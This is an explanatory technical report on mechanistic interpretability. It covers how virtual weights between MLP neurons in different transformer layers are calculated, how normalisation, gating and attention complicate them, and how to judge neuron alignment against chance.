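# Virtual weights between MLP neurons in different layers, and interference from superposition

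## Background: how MLP neurons write to and read from the residual stream

A virtual weight is the strength of the direct connection between two units in different layers of a transformer. In this report, the units are neurons in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Virtual weights are not stored in the model's files, but anyone who has the parameters can calculate them, because every layer adds its output to one shared vector, the residual stream, and later layers take their input from it.

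Research on such connections is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained network computes by studying its internal parts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. In that comparison, a readable table of connections between neurons would be a large piece of the source code.

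### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. In small models the vector has a few hundred dimensions, in large ones it can have tens of thousands. It then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Neither layer overwrites the vector. Each calculates something from it and adds the result back in. Writing $x$ for the vector at one token position, a block does this:

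$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x, \text{earlier positions})$$
$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

After the last block, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

The running vector is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. It does no processing of its own, which is why Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. What layer 3 adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so layer 20 can read it directly. Attention layers move information between token positions, but MLP layers work on each position separately, so a direct connection between two MLP neurons always runs within a single position.

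Real models are slightly more complicated, but the residual stream is still a running sum. Layers rescale the stream to a standard size before using it, and some models, including the Pythia family used in much of this research, run the attention and MLP layers of a block in parallel rather than in sequence.

### A neuron's read vector and write vector

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In the classic design, the output of one layer is a sum over its neurons:

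$$\text{MLP}(x) = b + \sum_i a_i\, w^{\text{out}}_i, \qquad a_i = \sigma\!\left(w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot \hat{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the rescaled residual stream. The dot product of $\hat{x}$ with neuron $i$'s read vector, $w^{\text{in}}_i$, measures how far the stream points in that direction. Adding a constant $b_i$ and applying the activation function $\sigma$ gives the neuron's activation, $a_i$. The activation function is typically close to ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron's write vector, $w^{\text{out}}_i$, is multiplied by $a_i$ and added to the stream. Researchers call the dot product "reading" and the addition "writing".

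A neuron's read and write vectors each have as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions, so we can take the dot product of an earlier neuron's write vector and a later neuron's read vector. This dot product is the virtual weight between the two neurons.

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, has a 512-dimensional stream and 2,048 neurons in each of its six layers. The 6.9-billion-parameter version has a 4,096-dimensional stream and about 524,000 neurons across all its layers.

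Usage of the word "neuron" varies. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reserves it for the activations $a_i$, immediately after the nonlinear function, and excludes the coordinates of the residual stream or of a layer's output. The paper's reason is that one could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour, so no single coordinate of the stream is special. The hidden layer of an MLP allows no such rotation, because $\sigma$ acts on each number separately, so its neurons are said to form a privileged basis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also defines neurons as these activations, and argues that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are by measuring after the output projection.

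The symmetry argument only shows that neurons could be meaningful units. To test whether they are, Gurnee and colleagues measured how well single neurons detected 21 compound words, such as "social security", and then repeated the test on random mixtures of the same activations. Individual neurons did better than the mixtures.

Most recent open models use a variant, the gated MLP, in which each neuron has two read vectors. With the common SwiGLU function the activation becomes

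$$a_i = \text{Swish}\!\left(w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot \hat{x}\right)\left(w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot \hat{x}\right)$$

where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied twelve gated models from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Gemma families (Gemma has a slightly different gate). They give the example of a neuron whose gate vector matches "the next word is a verb" and whose other read vector matches the word *review*. When the stream strongly indicates a verb, the activation is positive if the stream also leans towards *review* and negative if it leans away. A gated neuron can therefore subtract its write vector as well as add it.

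This makes the read vector of a gated neuron ambiguous. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, simplify the problem by treating each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. They do this because a strongly active gated neuron responds roughly to one direction, which is $w^{\text{in}} + w^{\text{gate}}$ when its activation is positive and $w^{\text{in}} - w^{\text{gate}}$ when it is negative.

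### Features and polysemantic neurons

Most neurons in language models don't seem to stand for one recognisable thing. If every neuron did, we could read a table of virtual weights as a labelled wiring diagram.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition. Gurnee and colleagues require that most humans would recognise the property. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) leans towards defining features as properties that would each have a dedicated neuron in a sufficiently large network.

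Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that its strength is how far the activations extend in that direction. This is a natural assumption because a later layer needs only a dot product to pick out a direction. It has also survived at least one apparent counterexample. One group trained a model to predict moves in the board game Othello and could recover the board state only with nonlinear methods. Follow-up work found that the board state was linear when pieces were labelled "the current player's" and "the opponent's" instead of "black" and "white". Gurnee and colleagues count this in favour of the assumption but call the overall evidence slim.

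A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports that one neuron in a small one-layer model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Such mixtures are easy to miss because people usually label a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it most. Gurnee and colleagues give an example from the smallest Pythia model. Over 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of one neuron's top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe". Labelling it a German-word neuron from those examples would miss that it also fires on "prime factors" and a huge variety of other unrelated phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar in Gemma 3 4B, a much more recent model. Its neurons were about as coherent as the learned features described below at their highest activations,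 but noticeably less coherent over the full range of activations.

### Superposition, in the stream and among the neurons

The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more than $d$ features, some of their directions must overlap. This overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes others appear weakly active. A network can tolerate interference if features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

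Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though the two are easy to confuse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features, each aligned with its own neuron, that are rotated together by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, which makes them polysemantic. The two feature directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost, so there is no superposition.

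Bricken and colleagues describe a second way that polysemanticity can arise, through training. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the model predicts that token perfectly and assigns equal probability to three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two of the inputs, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore does not establish superposition, which requires showing that there are more features than dimensions.

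Superposition can occur in two places, and the difference matters for connections between neurons.

The residual stream carries features from the layers that compute them to the later layers that use them. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage et al., 2021) points out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. All of these neurons communicate through the same vector, so the features stored in it can interfere. The interference between two features is the dot product of their directions, which can be small because high-dimensional spaces have room for many nearly perpendicular directions.

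Superposition among the neurons of an MLP layer occurs in computation, when the layer has to detect or combine more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps compute several. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models can hardly avoid this. GPT-3, with about 5 million neurons, probably has information on more than 5 million people, and recognising a name spread over several tokens takes a nonlinear step. They also found an apparent example in Pythia 1B, where three neurons in one layer all respond to "social security" and each also responds to many other things. Those other things differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed.

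Computing with features in superposition is harder than storing them, and less well understood, because the interference passes through the activation function. According to theoretical results that Shi and colleagues review, the number of yes-or-no features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its width $m$. For certain families of logical tasks, with limits on depth and parameters, the number it can compute grows no faster than $m^2/\log m$. Interference from both storage and computation can affect a virtual weight between two neurons, since each neuron may mix features and the residual stream between them carries many overlapping features.

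### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

One response to polysemantic neurons is to replace them with better units. Two devices do most of this work.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active units out of a large learned set. Given an activation vector $a$, it computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}\!\left(W_e(a - b_d) + b_e\right), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f + b_d$$

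and training penalises both the error in $\hat{a}$ and the total size of $f$, which pushes most entries of $f$ to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is then a candidate feature direction. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, with 8 billion samples of its activations, and concentrated on a version with 4,096 features. Many of those features were much easier to label than the neurons.

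A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model. It does not describe how the MLP layer got from its input to its output, and a transcoder is meant to fill that gap. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as a wide, sparsely active network that takes the MLP's input and learns to reproduce the MLP's output:

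$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

A transcoder's training loss is $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Transcoders can be very wide, and those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 units, or features, per layer. Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, which correspond to a neuron's read and write vectors, so the dot product that gives the connection between two neurons also gives the connection between two features. A transcoder only approximates the layer it replaces, so a connection between its features primarily describes the approximation.

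### Why read connections from weights

An easier way to study how parts of a model affect one another is to run the model on a prompt and trace what happens, but the trace covers only that prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate this with a feature for Polish surnames. Suppose an experiment on one input shows that this feature activates a second feature in a later layer. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the second feature, or whether there are inputs where the Polish feature is active and the later one isn't. Averaging over many inputs obscures the individual cases and still doesn't rule out exceptions.

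A virtual weight is the same for every input. An earlier unit's contribution to a later one is its activation times the virtual weight between them, adjusted for the rescaling of the stream. Only the activation and the rescaling vary with the input, so a full set of weights would also cover inputs that nobody has tried. That is attractive for safety work, because people keep discovering behaviours in large models long after training ends.

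In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) make the same distinction between explaining why a model did something on a specific example and reasoning about the model as a whole. They consider the second necessary for the most ambitious form of interpretability, and suspect that superposition may be the obstacle. All the weights are available, and each takes a single dot product to calculate, but the question is whether anyone can read the direct connections between neurons as the model's program.

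## Calculating the direct connection between two neurons

The formula for a virtual weight comes from expanding the later neuron's input. Before the activation function acts, neuron $j$ computes one number, its pre-activation:

$$z_j = w^{\text{in}}_j \cdot x + b_j$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at the neuron's token position. (This leaves out the rescaling of the stream, which comes back below.) The stream is a running sum that starts from the token's vector $x_0$, so splitting each MLP layer's output into its neurons gives

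$$x = x_0 + \sum_{\text{attention layers}} \text{Attn} + \sum_{\text{MLP layers}} \Big( b^{\text{out}} + \sum_i a_i\, w^{\text{out}}_i \Big)$$

The dot product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products. Substituting therefore gives

$$z_j = c_j + w^{\text{in}}_j \cdot x_0 + \sum_{\text{attention layers}} w^{\text{in}}_j \cdot \text{Attn} + \sum_i a_i \left( w^{\text{out}}_i \cdot w^{\text{in}}_j \right)$$

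where $c_j$ collects the constants and the last sum runs over every neuron in every earlier MLP layer. Neuron $i$ appears in that sum once. Its direct contribution to $z_j$ is its activation times $w^{\text{out}}_i \cdot w^{\text{in}}_j$, and this dot product is the virtual weight, $V_{ji}$.

One matrix product gives all the virtual weights between two layers. Let $W_I$ be the later layer's input matrix, with one read vector per row, and $W_O$ the earlier layer's output matrix, with one write vector per column. Then

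$$V = W_I^{\text{later}}\, W_O^{\text{earlier}}$$

and the entry in row $j$ and column $i$ is $V_{ji}$. Elhage and colleagues introduced virtual weights in this form, and pointed out that the product exists for any two layers, however many others lie between them. Some papers treat vectors as rows instead of columns, which reverses the order of the product.

### A worked example

Take a residual stream with three dimensions. Two earlier neurons have write vectors $a = (1,0,1)$ and $b = (0,2,0)$, and two later neurons have read vectors $p = (1,1,0)$ and $q = (1,0,-1)$. The virtual weights are:

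| | from $a$ | from $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| to $p$ | 1 | 2 |
| to $q$ | 0 | 0 |

How much a neuron contributes to $p$'s pre-activation depends on its activation as well as its weight. Suppose that on some token $a$ is active at 3 and $b$ at 0.5. Using the weights in the table, $a$ contributes $3 \times 1 = 3$ and $b$ contributes $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, so $a$ contributes three times as much even though its weight is half as large. The stream holds $3a + 0.5b = (3,1,3)$, and its dot product with $p$ is 4, the sum of the two contributions.

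The two zeros in the bottom row have different causes. Neuron $b$ writes only to the second coordinate, which $q$ does not read. Neuron $a$ adds the same amount to both coordinates that $q$ reads, but $q$ takes the difference between them, so the two contributions cancel. A neuron can therefore write to the coordinates that another neuron reads and still have no direct connection to it.

### Layer normalisation

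In nearly all language models, an MLP layer normalises the stream before reading it. The classic version, LayerNorm, is

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{s} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the entries of $x$, $s$ is their standard deviation, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction of the mean.

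Everything here except the division by $s$ is fixed after training, so it can move into the neuron's own parameters. The vector $\beta$ only adds a constant to the pre-activation, so it can join the bias. Instead of scaling the entries of the stream, $\gamma$ can scale the entries of the read vector. Subtracting the mean removes the part of $x$ that lies along the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$, and removing that part from the read vector has the same effect on the dot product. For a stream with $d$ dimensions, the adjusted read vector is

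$$\tilde{w}_j = M\,(\gamma \odot w^{\text{in}}_j), \qquad M = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

and neuron $i$'s contribution to $z_j$ becomes

$$\frac{a_i}{s}\left( w^{\text{out}}_i \cdot \tilde{w}_j \right)$$

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) puts the mean subtraction into the write vectors instead, which leaves the model's output unchanged. Either way, the folding has to come before any comparison of virtual weights, because each layer has its own $\gamma$. TransformerLens does this folding automatically when loading a model (Gibson, 2025, *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*).

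The division by $s$ can't be folded in, because $s$ depends on everything in the stream. In the example above, suppose the later layer uses RMSNorm with all learned scales equal to 1. The root mean square of $(3,1,3)$ is about 2.5, so $a$ contributes about 1.2 to $p$. Now let a third neuron add $(0,0,4)$ to the stream. This neuron has a virtual weight of zero to $p$, but it raises the root mean square to about 4.4, which reduces $a$'s contribution to about 0.7.

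*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard et al., 2026) therefore describes virtual weights in ordinary transformers as valid up to an input-dependent rescaling. All contributions to one layer at one token position are divided by the same $s$, so the rescaling can't change which earlier neuron contributes most to a given later neuron, or the ratio between any two neurons' contributions to it. Contributions to different layers are harder to compare, because each layer divides by its own $s$.

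The usual workaround is to record $s$ during a run and treat it as a constant. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. They estimated each head's direct effect on the score of the correct next token with $s$ held fixed, then compared the estimate with the change they got by subtracting the head's output from the final stream. The average error was about 49% of the average effect. The error is probably smaller for a pair of neurons, because a single neuron usually makes up less of the stream than a head does, but they didn't test that.

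They also produced versions of GPT-2 without this problem. They removed the normalisation layers one at a time, because removing them all at once broke the models beyond repair. In each layer, they replaced $s$ with its current average and fine-tuned the model for a number of steps before moving on to the next, starting with the layers that feed the MLPs. An extra training penalty kept the size of the stream similar across token positions. The procedure took 300 steps for GPT-2 Small and 800 for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On held-out web text, the normalisation-free GPT-2 Small has a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.01 for a control fine-tuned for just as long with normalisation intact. For GPT-2 XL, the losses are 2.51 and 2.48.

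In these models, the exact contribution is a virtual weight times an activation, divided by a known constant. However, their internals are similar but not identical to those of the original models. The modified models are also noticeably overconfident, and the XL version has an average loss above 130 on another dataset, the Pile, because it predicts a very small number of sequences very badly.

Part of the difference comes from neurons that act through $s$. The last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium contains "confidence neurons", which have large write vectors but shift all the output scores by about the same amount. They change how confident the model is by changing $s$, an effect that a dot product can't measure. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of the three strongest confidence neurons with their averages, the loss rose in the original model but didn't change in the normalisation-free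 one.

It is unclear how far the result extends beyond GPT-2. The 2025 paper concluded that normalisation cannot play a substantial role in language modelling, but the version published at the ICLR conference, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, concludes only that these models can perform comparably without it. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reports a second method, which removes normalisation gradually but keeps the final normalisation layer. It gets losses in the same range across the GPT-2 family. Removing the other normalisation layers would be enough for calculating connections between neurons, since the final one comes after the last MLP layer.

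Some newer models also normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, as Shabalin and Piotrowski note for Gemma 3. The write vector must then include the learned scales of this extra normalisation, and the contribution is multiplied by a second factor that varies with the input.

### Gated neurons

A gated neuron has two read vectors, so an earlier neuron has two virtual weights to it:

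$$V^{\text{in}}_{ji} = w^{\text{out}}_i \cdot w^{\text{in}}_j, \qquad V^{\text{gate}}_{ji} = w^{\text{out}}_i \cdot w^{\text{gate}}_j$$

Each of the two weights is as exact as the single weight of an ordinary neuron. But the neuron multiplies its two sums together, so it has no single pre-activation that every earlier neuron adds to.

Some researchers simply choose one of the two vectors. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), for instance, uses the gate vector to represent a neuron's input side. The sum and difference that Shabalin and Piotrowski use instead come from the gradient of the activation, which is the direction in which a small change to the stream raises the activation fastest. Write $g$ for the stream's dot product with the gate vector and $u$ for its dot product with $w^{\text{in}}$. When $g$ is large, $\text{Swish}(g)$ is close to $g$, so the activation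 is close to $gu$ and its gradient is close to

$$u\, w^{\text{gate}} + g\, w^{\text{in}}$$

This points along $w^{\text{in}} + w^{\text{gate}}$ if $u$ is about equal to $g$, and along $w^{\text{in}} - w^{\text{gate}}$ if $u$ is about equal to $-g$. Many papers call $w^{\text{in}}$ the "up" vector, so this is the "up plus or minus gate" approximation. It gives a virtual weight of $V^{\text{in}} + V^{\text{gate}}$ when the neuron's activation is strongly positive and $V^{\text{in}} - V^{\text{gate}}$ when it is strongly negative.

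The approximation needs a strongly open gate and two dot products of similar size. With $g = 4$ and $u = 1$, for example, the gradient is mostly $w^{\text{in}}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that large activations of both signs mostly occur with a positive gate. For 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average direction at high activation roughly matched the prediction. At low activations, Swish is not close to linear, so an analysis has to keep both weights.

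The sign of a virtual weight is easy to get wrong, because a positive weight can weaken the later neuron's response. Suppose $g = 4$ and $u = -4$, which makes the activation roughly $-16$. An earlier neuron that writes along $w^{\text{in}} - w^{\text{gate}}$ has a positive virtual weight, but it might move these to $g = 3$ and $u = -3$, for a weaker activation of about $-9$.

The sign and size of an individual virtual weight are also partly a matter of convention. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both $w^{\text{in}}$ and $w^{\text{out}}$ of a gated neuron doesn't change its output, because the activation and the vector it multiplies both change sign. But the flip reverses the sign of every virtual weight leaving the neuron. Similarly, doubling $w^{\text{in}}$ and halving $w^{\text{out}}$ doesn't change what the model computes, but it halves all the neuron's outgoing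 virtual weights. A large virtual weight from a neuron with small activations can therefore represent the same connection as a small virtual weight from a neuron with large activations.

### Paths through attention heads and other MLP layers

The expansion at the start of this section has a term for the attention layers, and an earlier neuron can also act through that term. An attention head reads the stream at one token position and writes to the stream at another. If neuron $i$ is active at position $m$ and neuron $j$ sits at position $n$, the contribution through head $h$ is, leaving out the rescaling,

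$$a_i(m)\; A^h_{nm} \left( w^{\text{in}}_j \cdot W^h_{OV}\, w^{\text{out}}_i \right)$$

The matrix $W^h_{OV}$ is fixed and maps what the head reads to what it writes. The attention weight $A^h_{nm}$ is the share of attention that the head at position $n$ gives to position $m$, and it depends on the input. The path through the head therefore has one extra matrix inside the dot product and one extra factor outside it, compared with the direct connection.

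The part in brackets still depends only on parameters, so each head has its own table of virtual weights. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads between neighbouring MLP layers, which adds 12 tables to the direct one. Elhage and colleagues compare the heads to relative positions in an image network, where two neurons have a separate weight for each relative position in the image.

Gibson shows that such a path can sometimes be read almost entirely from the weights. He studied six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, where the sources are tokens instead of earlier neurons. These heads spread their attention broadly and depend only weakly on content, so their attention weights can be approximated from token position, token identity and a few numbers taken from a single "calibration text". Gibson used this approximation to list the tokens that push each neuron up or down. Neuron 704 appears to separate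 Commonwealth from American English, since tokens such as "favour", "centre" and "BBC" push it up, while "color", "program" and "Texas" push it down. Attention would be much harder to approximate this way for heads that choose their targets by content.

A neuron can also influence where a head attends. Tan and colleagues list three virtual weights into each head, one for the values it copies and one each for the queries and keys that determine its attention pattern. The formula above doesn't include effects through the queries or keys, which change $A^h_{nm}$.

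Paths through an intermediate MLP layer have no such formula, because the neurons in that layer are nonlinear. Suppose neuron $i$ feeds neuron $k$, which feeds neuron $j$. How much $k$ changes when $i$ does depends on how far $k$'s input is above or below its threshold, which also depends on every other neuron or component that feeds $k$. If the input is well below the threshold, a small change in $i$ has almost no effect on $k$. Multiplying $V_{ki}$ by $V_{jk}$ therefore doesn't give the strength of the path, so the direct connection excludes intermediate MLPs. The table still contains both steps of the path as separate entries.

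An indirect path can cancel a direct one. In the three-dimensional example, suppose a neuron in an intermediate layer detects that $a$ is active at 3 and writes $(-3,0,-3)$. This adds $-3$ to $p$'s pre-activation and cancels $a$'s contribution, though the virtual weight from $a$ to $p$ is still 1. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in real models, where some neurons have write vectors that point almost opposite to their read vectors. They suggested that these neurons may be clearing information out of the residual stream.

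### The size and rank of the table

GPT-2 Small has 12 MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each. These form $12 \times 11 / 2 = 66$ pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and each pair has $3{,}072 \times 3{,}072 \approx 9.4$ million virtual weights. The total is about 623 million virtual weights, in a model with 124 million parameters. The calculation uses only the output matrices of the first 11 MLP layers and the input matrices of the last 11. These matrices hold about 52 million parameters, so there are exactly 12 virtual weights for each parameter used to calculate them.

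The table grows with the square of the number of neurons. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, which has 32 layers of 16,384 neurons, the same count gives about 133 billion direct connections. Tan and colleagues note that neuron-level graphs can exceed billions of edges even for fairly small language models, and they work with whole MLP layers and attention heads instead.

These entries can't vary independently. In GPT-2 Small the residual stream has 768 dimensions, so every row of a layer pair's table is a weighted sum of the same 768 rows, those of $W_O$. The table has 3,072 rows, but its rank, the size of the largest set of rows in which none is a weighted sum of the others, is at most 768. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes activations like the residual stream as the intermediate step in multiplying by a low-rank factorisation of a bigger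 matrix. One can keep the two factors, as Elhage and colleagues recommend for low-rank matrices in general, and calculate a row when it's needed, without storing the full table. The low rank also limits which patterns of connections a model can have, which becomes important once the features outnumber the dimensions.

### Rotating the residual stream

The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, so a useful measure of connection shouldn't depend on them. Virtual weights pass this test. A rotation is a matrix $R$ with $R^{\top}R = I$, and if it acts on both vectors, then

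$$(R\,w^{\text{out}}_i) \cdot (R\,w^{\text{in}}_j) = (w^{\text{out}}_i)^{\top} R^{\top} R\, w^{\text{in}}_j = w^{\text{out}}_i \cdot w^{\text{in}}_j$$

For example, a quarter turn about the third axis sends $(x,y,z)$ to $(-y,x,z)$. It turns $a$ into $(0,1,1)$, $b$ into $(-2,0,0)$ and $p$ into $(-1,1,0)$. The coordinates have changed, and $a$ no longer writes to the first one, but the virtual weights from $a$ and $b$ to $p$ are still 1 and 2.

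The model's output doesn't change either, as Ashkboos and colleagues proved for transformers with RMSNorm. A rotation preserves the length of a vector, so RMSNorm still divides by the same number. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which treats the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$ differently from other directions, but the theorem applies once we fold the mean subtraction into the write vectors and the learned scales into the read vectors.

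According to the glossary, the coordinates of a trained model may not be completely arbitrary, because rounding in computer arithmetic and the Adam training algorithm both treat the original coordinates slightly differently from rotated ones. This doesn't affect the virtual weights, which are the same in any coordinates.

### Activity and thresholds

A virtual weight gives the size of a contribution per unit of activation, but not when the contribution occurs. Two neurons can have a large virtual weight between them and never be active on the same token, for instance if the earlier one responds only to Korean text and the later one only to computer code. Whether they are active together depends on the model's inputs, which the dot product doesn't take into account. Multiplying the virtual weight by the earlier neuron's activation on a particular prompt adds information about that input, and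 attribution edges build on this idea.

Even when the earlier neuron is active, its contribution may not change the later neuron's activation. Suppose, again ignoring normalisation, that neuron $p$ has a ReLU activation function and a bias of $-3.5$. With $a$ active at 3 and $b$ at 0.5, the contributions are 3 and 1, so the pre-activation is 0.5 and $p$ is weakly active. The pre-activation is $-0.5$ if only $a$ is active and $-2.5$ if only $b$ is, so $p$ stays at zero in both cases. The contributions add exactly before the activation function, but $p$ is active only when both are present. Removing either one lowers $p$'s activation by 0.5, although $a$ contributes three times as much as $b$.

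Tan and colleagues derive a general version of this for whole components. When two small changes reach the same component, their interaction depends on both changes and on the curvature of everything downstream, so scoring the two connections separately can miss it. Gated neurons have interactions built in, because the effects of two earlier neurons multiply if one raises the gate's dot product and the other raises the dot product with $w^{\text{in}}$.

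The size of a contribution also doesn't reliably predict its effect on the model's output. In *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) disturbed the residual stream of Llama 3.2 3B in various directions while keeping the size of the resulting error fixed. The change in the model's predictions still varied with the direction, and was generally larger for directions they had estimated the output to be sensitive to.

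## What the connections look like in trained language models

Very few researchers have examined the direct connections between neurons in real language models. They usually compare directions instead of raw virtual weights, dividing the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors to get the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means that the later neuron reads exactly the direction the earlier one writes, and 0 means that the two directions are perpendicular. The cosine avoids the arbitrary scale of virtual weights, but a connection with a high cosine can still contribute little if the vectors or the activations are small.

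### How much alignment to expect by chance

Two unrelated directions are almost never exactly perpendicular. Given two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, we can rotate the space so that the first is $(1,0,\dots,0)$ and their cosine is the first coordinate of the second. The second vector's $d$ squared coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so the squared cosine averages $1/d$ and a typical chance cosine has magnitude about $1/\sqrt{d}$. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) uses this as the chance level for whole models and gives the exact distribution of the squared cosine, $\text{Beta}\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{d-1}{2}\right)$. When $d$ is large, the cosine itself is close to normally distributed.

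Anyone who searches many pairs for the best match will find something well above the typical value. Among $N$ random pairs, the largest cosine is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N / d}$, ignoring signs. The normal distribution gives slightly smaller and more accurate values:

| Stream width | Typical cosine | Largest, one neuron against a later layer | Largest, all pairs between two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
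| 768 (GPT-2 Small) | 0.036 | 0.13 (3,072 pairs) | 0.19 (9.4 million pairs) |
| 1,024 (GPT-2 Medium) | 0.031 | 0.11 (4,096 pairs) | 0.17 (16.8 million pairs) |
| 4,096 (Pythia 6.9B) | 0.016 | 0.06 (16,384 pairs) | 0.09 (268 million pairs) |

Which column a study uses matters a lot. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared the best cosine between each write vector and any single token's direction in the output matrix with the best cosine that a random direction gets in the same search. The median write vector exceeded this random baseline only in the last third of the layers, and not in every model.

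### Why trained weights need a stricter baseline

Trained vectors aren't spread evenly over all directions, so a cosine above the chance values in the table isn't enough to show a meaningful connection. Suppose every write vector in one layer has a cosine of 0.3 with some common direction, and so does every read vector in a later layer. If the vectors are otherwise random, the average pair has a cosine of $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. In GPT-2 Small, that average over all 9.4 million pairs would be 2.5 times the typical chance value.

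A few very large dimensions cause a similar problem. If 10 of the 768 dimensions held half of each vector's squared length, the typical cosine between otherwise random vectors would rise from 0.036 to about 0.16. Tens of thousands of neuron pairs between two layers would then have cosines above 0.4 by chance.

Some of this is easy to remove. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) subtracted the mean from every read and write vector before comparing them, since normalisation discards that component anyway. But this removes only one shared direction. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used a stricter test, comparing each later neuron's alignment with that of 2,000 neurons drawn at random from the same layer. If neurons throughout the layer tend to align with some direction, the random neurons do too, so the comparison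 cancels out the shared alignment.

### Kearney's comparison of GPT-2 and GPT-J

The earliest systematic comparison of neuron write and read vectors here is Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, a master's thesis at MIT. Kearney calculated the cosine between every write vector and every read vector in GPT-2 Medium and in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. (The thesis names GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, but the tables in its other experiment stop after 12, the depth of GPT-2 Small.)

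Most layers' write vectors matched the read vectors of their own layer best. Kearney had expected them to match those of the next few layers best, with the match fading further on. One set of histograms compares each write vector's highest cosine with any read vector in its own layer and its highest in the following layer. In both models, the own-layer values peak much higher. A second set of plots shows each write vector's best match in every layer. To keep these plots readable, Kearney included only neurons whose write vectors had a cosine of at least 0.4 with at least one read vector.

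The thesis doesn't compare 0.4 with chance, but by the calculation above, it is about 13 times the typical chance value in GPT-2 Medium and 26 times in GPT-J. If the directions were random, the largest value among the nearly 10 billion combinations of a write and a read vector in GPT-2 Medium would be only about 0.2. Kearney had no stricter baseline, so a direction shared by many neurons could still account for some of the matches.

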